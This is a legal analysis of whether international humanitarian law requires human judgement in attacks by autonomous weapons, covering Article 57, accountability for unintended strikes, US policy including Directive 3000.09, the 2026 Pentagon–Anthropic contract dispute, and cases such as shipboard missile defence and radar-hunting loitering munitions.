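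Jensen's best evidence comes from ordinary military practice. He borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot sets out to bomb an enemy position. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has already reviewed the target, and ground staff have loaded the details into the aircraft. Bad weather hides the target, so the pilot relies on his superiors' briefing, an onboard computer that suggests when to release the bomb, and the bomb's guidance system. The pilot never gathers intelligence or carries out a legal analysis. Jensen notes that such attacks happen all the time and that much artillery fire is similar.

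The example is a good answer to the view that the person releasing the weapon must personally judge the target. It gives less support to Jensen's wider claim, because people in the targeting cell did judge the target. Ekelhof concludes that armed forces distribute control among many people, which is different from doing without people. Quéguiner describes the chain similarly. Planners usually depend on intelligence from others and need no personal knowledge of the target, but he holds that each link in the chain carries its own liability.

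Jensen also argues that the law does not require human judgement because states have not agreed that it does. This does not follow. Disagreement makes it hard to show that a new customary rule has emerged, but a treaty can still bind parties who disagree about its meaning, since otherwise any government could weaken a treaty by disputing it.

Jensen rejects the criticism that autonomous weapons leave nobody to blame. He argues that "those who plan or decide" includes commanders at every level, and he extends responsibility to the people who develop, review and approve weapons. A broad enough understanding of the phrase, he says, "leaves no accountability gap". But all these planners, commanders and reviewers are human. If Article 57 places its duties on them, they are the ones who must verify and decide, and the remaining dispute is about how much of that they can do through a machine. Present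 law "does not bite on machines", as a participant in the Stockholm workshop told Bruun and colleagues, so Jensen cannot be right under that law when, in one sentence, he includes the weapon itself among those who bear responsibility.

Jensen and the ICRC would disagree about a harder case. An officer sends a thoroughly tested weapon into a town district she knows almost nothing about, trusting it to find enemy armoured vehicles and to hold fire when civilians are near. On the ICRC's argument, she has broken the law because she cannot have determined that the strikes would be lawful. Jensen would allow the attack if reviewers had shown that the weapon could determine this itself.

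Article 57(2)(a) partly supports each side. If the weapon's sensors can detect far more than the officer could see, sending it may be the best feasible way to verify targets. But she also has to refrain from launching an attack that may be expected to cause excessive harm, and she has no basis for an expectation about a place she knows nothing about. She could base one on the weapon's record in similar districts, but she would have to find out whether this district is similar, including how many people still live there and what they drive. So the text seems to require a person to make an informed decision before the launch, though not necessarily to judge each vehicle herself.

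### What the drafters took for granted

The delegates who negotiated the Protocol between 1974 and 1977 assumed that people would plan and decide attacks. Lawyers disagree about whether the law now requires people to do so. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They may use the drafting record to confirm that meaning, or to settle it if it is still unclear.

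The wording and context of Article 57 both suggest that "those who plan or decide" are human beings. Article 82 of *Additional Protocol I* requires states to have legal advisers available for military commanders, and Article 83 expects the authorities who apply the treaty to know its text. These provisions make sense only if human beings make the decisions. The purpose of protecting civilians is less decisive, since it favours whichever arrangement protects them better.

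The drafting record shows that delegates argued about which ranks the words "plan or decide" should cover. Switzerland complained that the wording was ambiguous and might burden junior soldiers with a responsibility that belonged to their superiors. Jensen reports that Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden made similar statements. Most delegations preferred a single provision for all situations, because in close combat even a junior commander may have to make very serious decisions about civilians. A 1987 commentary on the Protocol concludes that the high command must train its personnel well enough to make such decisions correctly.

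Jensen sees confirmation in the conference record that responsibility extends through the whole chain of command. His opponents could point out that the delegates cared a good deal about whether the person deciding was fit to decide. Nobody at the conference seems to have proposed handing the decision to a machine, so the delegates neither rejected nor approved the idea.

Jensen quotes the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who calls the human-centred approach merely a product of the history of the law of armed conflict. It probably is, but so are most legal duties, and they still bind people. It seems more useful to ask whether the text contains a particular assumption.

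Article 57(2)(a) names people, so an armed force cannot remove them from planning and deciding, but "everything feasible" leaves them free to use any method of verification that works. A hospital rule from 1960 that requires the nurse who gives an injection to check the dose would work in a similar way. Whoever wrote it assumed that she would read the label with her own eyes, but did not write this down, so today's nurse may use a scanner. The writer also assumed that there would be a nurse, and did put that in the rule. A hospital that replaces her with an automatic pump can argue that the rule is out of date, or that the nurse who sets up the pump is the one giving the injection, but it cannot claim to follow the rule with no nurse at all.

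This argument is weaker for states outside the Protocol, because they are not bound by its reference to "those who plan or decide". The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law places the duty to verify on "each party to the conflict", without mentioning those people. Customary law may still assume that people do the verifying.

### Calling off an attack

The rule requiring an attack to be cancelled or suspended does not specify who must act, but Quéguiner reads it as a "special and personal obligation" on all members of the armed forces who learn something new during an operation. In his example, a tank driver ordered to fire on a bridge notices a crowd of fleeing civilians sheltering underneath. The driver may not assume that the planners have allowed for them. He must at least pause so that the civilians can leave or his superiors can confirm the order in the new circumstances. Quéguiner also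 describes a pilot in the 1999 campaign who noticed a church close by after launching a guided weapon at a radar. The pilot steered the weapon away, and it exploded harmlessly in the woods.

An autonomous weapon may have no driver or pilot to notice the crowd or the church. The rule applies when a problem "becomes apparent", and if nobody is watching, it may never become apparent. But a military could not escape the duty by failing to watch when watching would be easy, because Article 57(1) requires constant care.

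Jensen would let the weapon itself detect reasons to cancel an attack. He says it must be able to cancel in response to outside information or evidence it has gathered. He also points out that soldiers have never been able to call back a shell after firing it, so the law cannot demand that every weapon be recallable to the last second. That is true, but a shell lands within a minute or so. A munition that circles for hours is in the air long enough for a school bus to arrive and for the operators to respond.

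The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to be built so that users can monitor them and switch them off in time. Failing that, it asks for an effective mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. This second option is a significant concession because it implies that a person does not have to supervise every autonomous weapon until it strikes, even on a reading of IHL that requires people to assess each attack.

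### An unlawful strike that nobody intended

Some people also argue that a human must judge each target, so that there is always someone to hold to account. Courts cannot try a weapon. SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* calls it undisputed that humans must retain responsibility for this reason, and states in the GGE have accepted the principle. War crimes also require a guilty state of mind, and if a machine selects the target, there may be nobody who meant to hit it or even knew about it.

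The earlier valley example can test this. A captain launches a loitering munition against enemy tanks at harvest time. The munition's manual includes a warning that the software sometimes mistakes large tractors for tanks in hot weather, and her unit's drone filmed tractors in the valley that morning. She has not read the warning or looked at the footage. The munition hits a tractor and kills three farm workers.

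The attack was unlawful because the captain did not do everything feasible to verify that the munition would strike only military objectives. The ICRC also considers it indiscriminate to activate an autonomous weapon where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. But neither the captain nor anyone else wanted to kill farm workers.

Under Article 91, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces and must pay compensation if the case demands it. The captain belongs to her state's armed forces, and she launched the munition. Boulanin and Bo (2023) note in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* that lawyers dispute how deliberate a violation of distinction must be before a state is responsible for it. Her failure to take precautions is a safer basis for the claim, since Article 57 is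 meant to prevent carelessness. The farm workers' families would therefore have a sound legal argument, though they might struggle to find a court that would hear it.

Convicting the captain of a war crime would be much harder. Under Article 85(3), an attack on civilians is a grave breach only if the attacker acts wilfully, and an indiscriminate attack is one only if the attacker also knows that it will cause excessive harm. The Rome Statute also generally requires intent and knowledge. The captain was careless, but she did not know about the tractors, so she probably did not commit a war crime.

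Small changes to the facts would make her position worse. If she had read the warning, seen the film and launched the munition anyway, a prosecutor could call her reckless. Boulanin and Bo treat it as an open question whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. They also leave open whether an omission is enough, so it is unclear whether she would have committed a war crime if she had watched the munition turn towards the tractor and not pressed the button to stop it.

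Article 86(2) deals with command responsibility. A superior can face penal or disciplinary consequences for a subordinate's breach if he knew, or had information from which he should have concluded, that it was happening or about to happen, and failed to take all feasible measures against it. The captain's colonel might well be liable if he knew that his captains regularly ignored the manual. But the article requires a breach by a subordinate, and a munition is not a subordinate. If the captain had done everything right and the software had failed in a way that no one could foresee, there would be no breach for the colonel to prevent. Before the International Criminal Court, command responsibility also requires a crime by forces under the superior's command. If the captain lacked the state of mind for a war crime, the colonel will normally escape conviction too.

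Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons obscure command responsibility because the machine, its developers and its operators share the decision, and that no single actor can definitively be held responsible. This goes too far in the tractor case, where the state and the captain are both easy to identify and the obstacle to convicting the captain is her state of mind. A gunner who fires at a tractor because he carelessly mistakes it for a tank will usually escape conviction for the same reason. Criminal law is also not the only remedy. Jensen cites the legal scholar Laura Dickinson, who recommends administrative accountability through inquiries, sanctions and reforms within the armed forces or the wider government. These can address carelessness even when prosecutors cannot prove intent.

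Autonomous weapons make incidents harder to investigate. Investigators need to know whether a technical fault or somebody's unlawful conduct caused the deaths, and Boulanin and Bo warn that machine-learning software may be too opaque for them to find out. Even after ruling out a fault, investigators may have to sort through decisions that many people made at different times. Boulanin and Bo recommend that states settle in advance who is responsible for what, keep records of decisions and use software that investigators can examine. They add that any ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons should cover designs that make it impossible to trace the cause of an incident.

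### Whether someone must judge each target

The tractor case does not suggest that a responsible person has to judge every target. The captain is answerable for launching the munition in that valley on that day while knowing so little about what it might hit, and she would be just as answerable if she had never seen the tractor. Criminal intent does not depend on seeing the victim either. An officer who sets a weapon's target profile to match ambulances intends to attack ambulances, even if he is asleep when the weapon finds one.

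Responsibility requires a person with the authority to stop the launch and enough information to foresee the likely results, and a weapon predictable enough to make foresight possible. Without these, a military could still name someone as responsible, but it would be blaming that person for something he had no real chance to prevent. These requirements would rule out some weapons and many uses, but an armed force could meet them and still let software select the individual vehicles.

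Deriving the duty from the need for blame is also circular. Boulanin and Bo point out that state responsibility and criminal guilt both depend on what IHL requires. A court could convict the captain for failing to judge each target herself only if the law already obliged her to do so, which is the point in dispute.

A more promising version of the argument concerns the reasons an officer can give after an attack. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who suggests that the rules may be vague by design. If someone challenges an attack, the commander has to defend it by appealing to experience and to how they interpreted the situation at the time. An officer who had left the weighing to software could explain why she trusted it, perhaps by citing excellent test results, but she might have no view of her own on why three deaths were not excessive. Article 57 does not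 expressly require her to have such a view, but it does require her not to launch an attack if the expected harm would be excessive. It is hard to see how she could be confident of obeying that rule without some idea of what the software classifies as excessive.

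## The United States position and what it would let a military delegate

The United States never ratified Additional Protocol I, so the protocol's phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" does not bind it as treaty law, but it has explained in some detail when its commanders may rely on a machine. The 2021 SIPRI report places it among the states that care more about avoiding unlawful effects than about who or what acts. Its position is the best documented of that group, but the position in its own papers is more cautious than that description suggests.

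### What American officials have told the GGE

The fullest statement of the United States position is *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper it submitted to the GGE. The paper treats existing IHL as a comprehensive framework for autonomy in weapons. It adds that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions bind combatants and the parties to a conflict and "do not impose duties on machines", a view the ICRC shares.

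The ICRC and the United States disagree about what counts as an attack. For the ICRC, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates it. American officials think that activation might not be an attack, and that a single firing might be just one part of a larger attack. This gives a commander more latitude, because she could weigh civilian harm against the advantage of a whole operation instead of justifying each strike. But if the attack begins only when the weapon fires, there may be nobody present to assess it. The 2019 paper avoids this problem in practice by having the commander assess the risk to civilians from activating the weapon.

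American officials distinguish three uses of autonomy. An operator may pick out an enemy missile battery and fire a missile that recognises the battery's radar emissions and homes in on them. A machine may help a person choose a target, as a radar does when it traces incoming shells back to the gun that fired them. Or a weapon may select targets that its user did not know about when activating it, such as rockets later fired at a convoy or tanks that later drive into a minefield on a mountain pass.

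Only the last use fully raises the dispute between the two readings. The United States holds that a commander can respect distinction by intending to hit whatever military objectives turn up, provided that the weapon reliably finds them and nothing else. She must also expect that any civilian harm will not be excessive, and take further feasible precautions such as warnings, monitoring or a self-destruct mechanism. A person therefore judges the type of target and the risk, and the machine picks the individual target. This division is close to what the text of Article 57 seems to require.

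*U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists what a commander should consider before using such a weapon, including the civilians likely to be in the area while it operates, how well it selects targets, and how many military objectives it is likely to encounter there. An officer who sends a well-tested weapon into a district she knows almost nothing about would have trouble showing that she had used "all available and relevant information".

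The same document holds designers, developers, procurement officials, commanders and operators responsible for their own decisions under IHL, and rules out using a machine as an excuse. But it states that unintended harm from accidents or malfunctions is not a violation "as such".

More recent American statements concern the wording of possible new rules. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani report in *Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that American delegates told the GGE in March 2025 and March 2026 that existing law does not require fixed standards such as "meaningful human control". In 2026 the delegates rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Mako and Al-Thani add that the delegates repeatedly argue that IHL already requires human judgement on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

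If that account is right, US delegates accept that the law requires human judgement, so the United States does not hold a purely effects-based reading. The delegates dispute how much judgement is required, how early it can be exercised, and whether a treaty should fix the amount. Their position fits the 2019 paper only if sensible reliance on a machine can itself count as judgement, which makes it a very permissive form of the middle reading.

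The British position is nearer to the American one than the SIPRI grouping implies, since Britain too would let machines make evaluations as far as the technology allows. Russia, like the United States, opposes new binding rules, according to Al-Monitor (2026), but it emphasises human operators' failings more than the American papers do, which mention only stress and confusion. Israel shares the emphasis on effects but appears to have published less about which tasks it would delegate. Britain and Russia must reconcile delegation with Article 57 because they are parties to the Protocol, unlike the United States and Israel, which are bound only by customary law.

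### Directive 3000.09: law or policy?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is the best-known American phrase on the subject, and it comes from the department's internal policy. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

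The rule requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise judgement at the appropriate level, but it does not define that level. The Congressional Research Service (2019) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of judgement suits every context. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping this ambiguity, which looks deliberate given the 2018 explanation.

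The directive also requires testers to try a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. If the weapon can't finish its work within the time and area that its users intended, it must stop or seek an operator's input. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles, but autonomous weapons are exempt only if their targets are objects. An autonomous weapon meant to select people as targets would have to go through the review, but it could pass. Breaking Defense quoted an official in 2023 as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

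The directive is a policy that binds the department's own staff, and breaking it would not in itself violate IHL. It also does not show that the United States considers its standard a legal duty, since a government may require human judgement only because it thinks this prudent.

Policy is also easy to change. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that.

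Congress could write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June that would do so. The draft would also require ways for people to supervise and stop a weapon, and records of how it selected its targets. The House version left more to the Pentagon's discretion, and Liang was unsure whether the Senate text would become law. Even if it did, it would be American law and would not settle what IHL requires of anyone else.

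### An attack, stage by stage

Suppose an army wants to destroy rocket launchers that fire from farmland around a village. The American papers cover some stages of such an attack, and the same reasoning can apply to the rest.

Finding the launchers is the easiest task to delegate. Radar can trace rockets back to their launch point, and drones can search the fields. The army needs to know how often its sensors detect a real launcher, and in what weather, but a missed launcher is mainly a military problem. The risk to civilians comes later, when a person or a machine acts on the detection.

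Identifying military objectives requires much better evidence. Under the American test, whether a person may rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective depends on how rarely the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether the person gives proper weight to other information, and how urgent the decision is. A low error rate can mislead when civilian objects far outnumber military ones. Suppose the software recognises 95 per cent of launchers and mistakes only 1 per cent of civilian lorries for launchers. In a district with 10 launchers and 2,000 lorries, it would flag nine or ten launchers and about 20 lorries, so about two thirds of the vehicles it flagged would be civilian. On a stretch of front with no civilian traffic, the same software would almost always be right.

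Anyone applying an effects-based reading should therefore ask how often the machine will be wrong where the army plans to use it. The 2020 commentary supports this because, under its guidance, commanders should consider how many civilians and how many military objectives are likely to be in the area.

A second check helps verify the target only if it does not repeat the first one's mistakes. Two programs trained on the same pictures may both mistake a hay trailer for a launcher, so a match between the picture and a radar trace is stronger evidence than a match between the two programs. American officials also want the context to support the machine's assessment. They consider it unreasonable to strike at once if the machine often errs, the context contradicts its assessment and there is time to find out more. Their standard here is "due regard" for civilians, which sounds looser than the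 Protocol's duty to do everything feasible to verify targets.

Software could estimate how many people are near the launcher and how many a strike would kill. Testers can compare such estimates with the results of earlier strikes, but they have no comparable way to check whether software is right that a given number of deaths would be excessive.

Choosing the weapon is more suitable to delegate, because most of the work is comparison. A program could compare warheads, angles and times of day and propose the combination that destroys the launcher with the least danger to the village. An army can judge the program by how accurately it predicted blast damage in past attacks. If it performs better than the staff officers who did this work, an effects-based reading gives no reason to keep them doing it.

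At the next stage, the weapon may strike without a further order if tests show it consistently hits launchers and nothing else. The enemy will try to fool it, perhaps by disguising a launcher as a farm vehicle. If engineers then loosen the target profile to catch the disguised launcher, they would endanger real farm vehicles, so the tests would have to start again.

Cancelling an attack requires a different ability from recognising a target. A munition that is excellent at recognising launchers may be poor at detecting children who walk into the field ten seconds before impact. Testers would need to measure how often it fails to break off when it should, and because occasions for breaking off are rare, they would have to stage many of them. An effects-based reading would allow a military to do without a human supervisor only if the munition detected late arrivals at least as reliably as the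 supervisor would. That standard may be easier to meet than it seems. The ICRC (2019), in a paper for the GGE, warned that human supervision does not solve every problem, because supervisors trust machines too much and lose track of the situation.

After the strike, the system could assess the result. American officials expect automatic logs to help investigators, software to flag unusual incidents, and weapons to record where their unexploded ammunition lies. These are advantages, but a munition that misidentified a hay trailer as a launcher will record that it destroyed a launcher. The army needs another sensor, or people on the ground, to discover the mistake. Otherwise the weapon's record will list such errors as successes, and later commanders will rely on it.

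Even if machines do all this, under the American position a commander still decides to use the weapon, assesses the available information in good faith and answers for the decision. The American papers do not go as far as a more thorough effects-based reading, which would let software make that decision too if its record were good enough.

### What the effects-based reading still forbids

Boulanin and colleagues survey the rules and derive three conditions for using autonomous weapons lawfully. People must be able to foresee reliably whether a weapon's effects would break the rules. They must be able to administer its operation so that it follows the rules on attacks, for instance by confining the munition to certain fields for 20 minutes. They must also be able to trace its operation and effects back to the people responsible.

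Anyone who cares about lawful effects has reason to accept the first two conditions, because a weapon that nobody can predict or confine will eventually hit the wrong target. The traceability condition comes instead from the rules on state responsibility and war crimes, which determine who is accountable when something goes wrong. A munition could have only lawful effects, destroying nothing but launchers for a year, and still leave investigators unable to establish who had set its target profile or approved its use.

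The United States has its own reason to insist on traceability. If harm from a malfunction is not in itself a violation, someone must be able to show what the weapon did and why. Otherwise, a state could pass off a careless attack as a technical fault.

American officials also accept that every use of a weapon would be unlawful if its autonomous functions made it inherently indiscriminate. They define such weapons narrowly, as those that cannot be used in line with distinction and proportionality. A weapon too dangerous to use in a town could still be lawful on the open sea if it were safe to use there, though using it in the town would remain unlawful.

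The ICRC's stricter test would also exclude weapons too opaque for their users to understand. Extensive trials can answer that objection only if the weapon is used in conditions like those of the trials. Suppose the launcher software learned from desert footage and came to rely on the deep tracks that heavy vehicles leave in sand. It would do well in desert trials, but in farmland, where tractors also leave deep tracks, it might attack the tractors.

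Engineers who could see what the software relied on would expect this failure, but a commander with only the test scores would not. An explanation of what the software relies on may be the best reason to trust a weapon outside the conditions it was tested in, and armies cannot choose to fight only in those conditions. Opacity is therefore a strong argument against many uses of a weapon. It is a weaker argument that the weapon is unlawful everywhere, because some settings, such as a ship's defence against missiles at sea, vary much less.

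The ICRC's concern about weapons that change their own behaviour after activation is harder to answer. The effects-based reading depends on test results, and these no longer describe the weapon in use if it has learned something new since the test. A lawyer might still defend software that adjusts only within limits that testers have explored, such as software that adapts a sensor to background noise.

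Directive 3000.09 reflects similar concerns. Again as a matter of policy, it requires technologies that relevant personnel can audit and explain, and a new senior review if changes to a weapon's algorithms take it beyond what officials approved. Drafters in Geneva dropped a passage asking states to keep a weapon's effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable", and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked them to restore it.

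### Whether machines would spare civilians

American officials present autonomy as a way to protect civilians as well as to win battles. In the 2019 working paper, they argue that it can make weapons more accurate and help people make better decisions under stress. They suggest, for example, that a system able to target enemy forces entering an area could discriminate better than a minefield or artillery fire. On this argument, the law might sometimes require delegation, because using a reliable autonomous function when one is available might be one of the precautions an attacker should take.

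The paper supports this case with examples but no data. A missile that homes in on a battery an operator has chosen will probably miss less often than an unguided one. That is a good reason to automate guidance, but it gives little support for letting a machine choose the target. For weapons that choose their own targets, the paper's comparison is with mines and artillery, which set a low standard, and a commander might instead have used a drone with an attentive crew, or waited.

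Better evidence would come from having people and software judge the same scenes under the same time pressure, including scenes with decoys and civilians who behave oddly, and comparing their errors. Investigators would also have to check real strikes using evidence other than the weapon's own log. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia counts against the optimistic view, but one incident with an experimental weapon cannot show how often such weapons err.

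Safer attacks also do not guarantee a safer war. Suppose a new munition halves the civilian deaths in each strike, and the army carries out three times as many strikes because they are cheap and quick. Civilian deaths would rise by half, yet every strike could be lawful, because IHL assesses each attack separately. The humanitarian case is plausible for tasks such as guidance, but it remains a hypothesis for the choice of targets.

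### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the meaning of "lawful" became an issue in government contracting for AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, supplied it to American defence and intelligence agencies on terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the arrangement broke down after the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told the company in autumn 2025 to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

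Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that mistakes could have grave consequences. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

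The two sides may not have been far apart on the weapons. According to WFMD, an American radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But Hegseth would not give a supplier a veto.

If a contract allows every lawful use, its limits depend on how one reads the law. If the law requires human judgement, the contract already bars letting Claude decide by itself whether a vehicle is a lawful target, but if the law requires only lawful effects, the contract bars this only if Claude would do it badly. Amodei's assessment of reliability, if correct, would then rule out many such uses under the American government's own test, because a commander cannot reasonably rely on a machine that makes too many mistakes. The parties' dispute was largely about whose assessment of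 reliability should count. Any effects-based limit would raise the same difficulty, because the military that wants to use the weapon usually also gathers and judges the evidence.

OpenAI published the main clause of its agreement with the Pentagon in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That exception may be very small, because under the effects-based reading the law contains no general requirement of human control, and Directive 3000.09 uses the phrase "human judgment". Within days of the agreement, American delegates in Geneva were rejecting the term "human control" altogether.

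OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes cannot loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) addressed that problem within days in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*. In the published wording, the directive's date appears in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control has no date. OpenAI also provides its models only through the cloud and does not install them on devices such as drones. This technical safeguard seems firmer than the contractual wording, though it would not prevent a cloud model from proposing targets to people.

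AI suppliers now have less room to set their own limits. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the June memorandum orders the government to end contracts with companies that want to restrict how it uses their products.

Two courts have reached different results on the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to reject Anthropic's challenge to a separate designation under another statute (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November,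 when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely.

At the hearing in May, two of the appeals judges treated the model's opacity as a reason for the government to be cautious. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao as calling the model "a fundamental black box". The California court noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other such models. If opacity is a reason to keep a model out of the Pentagon's systems, it is also a reason to doubt that a commander could foresee what a weapon running on any similar model would strike. Neither case depended on IHL, so the Pentagon's lawyers still make the initial decision about which uses of autonomous weapons are lawful.

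## Missile defence, radar hunters and a soldier who surrenders

How much a military may leave to a weapon depends partly on what the weapon attacks. A missile flying at a ship is a military objective until it explodes or falls into the sea. An army's air-defence radar usually remains one for the whole war. A soldier can become protected from attack within a second by raising his hands to surrender.

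### A ship's gun

Many warships carry a rapid-fire gun as their last defence against missiles. Radar tracks approaching objects, software compares their speed and course with those of an attacking missile, and the gun fires when they match. An operator watches and can stop it. The gun is still an autonomous weapon, and the definition the United States proposed in 2024 expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises.

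When the captain switches the gun on, she knows what sort of object it will fire at and how far it can reach. She can use the ship's other radars and the radio to find out whether civil aircraft are nearby. She does not know whether a missile will come, or from which direction. The United States applies its test of reliability, described earlier, to a similar system that shoots down projectiles aimed at a particular place, unit or vehicle, and suggests precautions such as warning civil air traffic and firing rounds that self-destruct in flight.

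The effects-based reading permits the gun if the tests are good, and the human-judgement reading permits it too. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers the last five kilometres in about 15 seconds. In that time an operator may notice that something has gone badly wrong, but cannot examine each missile, especially when six arrive together. If IHL required a person to judge every target individually, navies would have been breaking it for decades. The ICRC does not accuse them of that, and cites supervised guns like this one as an example of militaries keeping autonomous weapons within limits. On the human-judgement reading, the captain's judgement about a type of target, a small area and a short period must therefore be enough, at least where hardly anything else in the sky behaves like a missile.

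The two readings could still differ on whether the operator is needed. If years of trials showed that he had never prevented a bad shot and had sometimes prevented a good one, a navy that accepted the effects-based reading could give him other duties. The ICRC wants a new treaty that would normally keep someone in that role. But near a harbour full of helicopters and light aircraft, the captain could not be confident that the gun would fire only at missiles. Both readings would then require her to restrict it or switch it off.

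### A munition that hunts radars

A loitering munition built to destroy radars, such as Israel's Harpy, flies to a search area, picks up radio pulses, compares them with a stored library of radar signals, and dives at the source when it finds a match. The US military has also deployed munitions that can complete an attack sequence on their own once someone fires them, according to the American think tank CNAS (2021).

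Suppose an officer sends a radar hunter over an area of 40 by 40 kilometres for two hours. She knows which signals will trigger it, where it will search and when it will run out of fuel, but not whether any radar will be transmitting, where that radar will be or what will be next to it.

The target profile is fairly good, because a radar that is transmitting is in use and an air-defence radar's pulses differ from a weather radar's. But the munition detects only the kind of transmitter, not who is operating it or why, and an enemy could put a decoy transmitter on the roof of a clinic.

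According to the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), nobody has to program the machine itself to assess whether a target is a military objective. The ICRC would agree that the munition makes no legal assessment, and therefore holds that a person must make sure that every signal the munition might match will come from a lawful target. It is harder to say when that person must do this.

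### When the attack begins

Many of the rules on attacks refer to the circumstances at the time of the attack, so the point at which an attack starts affects who has to judge it and with what information. Boulanin and colleagues raise several possible starting points, which have different consequences for the radar hunter.

| When the attack begins | Who can judge it then | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
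| Programming, when engineers define the targets | The engineers and whoever approves the signal library | The judgement may be months old and cannot take account of the surroundings |
| Activation | The officer who launches the munition | She has to foresee what it might find |
| Arrival in the search area | The officer, if she still has a radio link | She may have newer information, but only if she can still intervene |
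| Selection of a target | The munition, unless somebody is watching | Either a machine applies the rules or nobody does |

Under any of these answers, IHL would still bind a military before the attack began, because the duty of constant care covers military operations in general.

In its 2025 position paper, the ICRC says that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and it counts each strike as a separate attack. A munition that fired small missiles at three radars would carry out three attacks, all begun by the same press of a button. Each strike must therefore be lawful in its own right, and a person is present when each attack begins.

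The ICRC's first argument, that a person can make the legal assessment no later than activation, will not persuade anyone who thinks software may make it. Its second argument, an analogy with mines, does not assume that a person must make the assessment. Under the 1996 protocol on mines, several rules that normally govern attacks apply from the moment a soldier lays a mine, although it may explode weeks later. Boulanin and colleagues think activating an autonomous weapon is probably the closest equivalent to laying a mine, with a possible exception for weapons that are activated far away and start searching only on arrival.

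American officials also cite mines, but to support a more permissive conclusion. They argue that because soldiers can lawfully lay anti-tank mines without intending to destroy any particular tank, a commander may activate a weapon without knowing which target it will strike. Maya Brehm wrote *Defending the Boundary* (2017) for the Geneva Academy, which studies IHL and human rights. The paper finds support for both sides in the example of mines, arguing that human control over a weapon's effects need not be absolute, because states have accepted weapons that act by themselves within set limits, but that states can also change their minds about those limits, as most did when they banned anti-personnel mines.

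The comparison with mines is weakest on location. A mine stays where the soldier put it, so an army can record its position, fence off the field and warn people nearby. An army can't fence off 1,600 square kilometres of countryside for a munition that might strike anywhere in it, so the officer who launches the munition needs to know more in advance than a soldier who lays a mine behind a fence.

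### Judging every strike in advance

If the attack begins at activation, the user must be satisfied at that point about "any and all possible strikes". The ICRC limits this requirement, which would be impossible to meet if taken literally, to reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances. Bruun and colleagues likewise report that states do not expect commanders to be absolutely certain. Some states ask for "reasonable" or "sufficient" certainty, without saying how much that is.

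Participants in the 2022 Stockholm workshop drew up a more practical list of what users should know: what kinds of people or objects the weapon could strike, what makes it strike, how the surroundings affect it, how and when they can intervene, what affects whether the attack is lawful, and how the weapon might go wrong. The officer using the radar hunter would need a reasonably complete list of the transmitters in the area. If a civil airport there used a radar that resembled one in the weapon's library, she would have to redraw the area or remove that signal from the library. If she had no idea what else might trigger the munition, the ICRC would call the attack indiscriminate even if it happened to destroy only radars.

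She would also have to consider the number of munitions. If each strike has a 2 per cent chance of hitting a civilian transmitter, and the errors are independent, 30 strikes have about a 45 per cent chance of hitting at least one. The ICRC counts these as 30 separate attacks, but it also requires her to consider them all before activation, and it wants a limit on the number of strikes in one operation.

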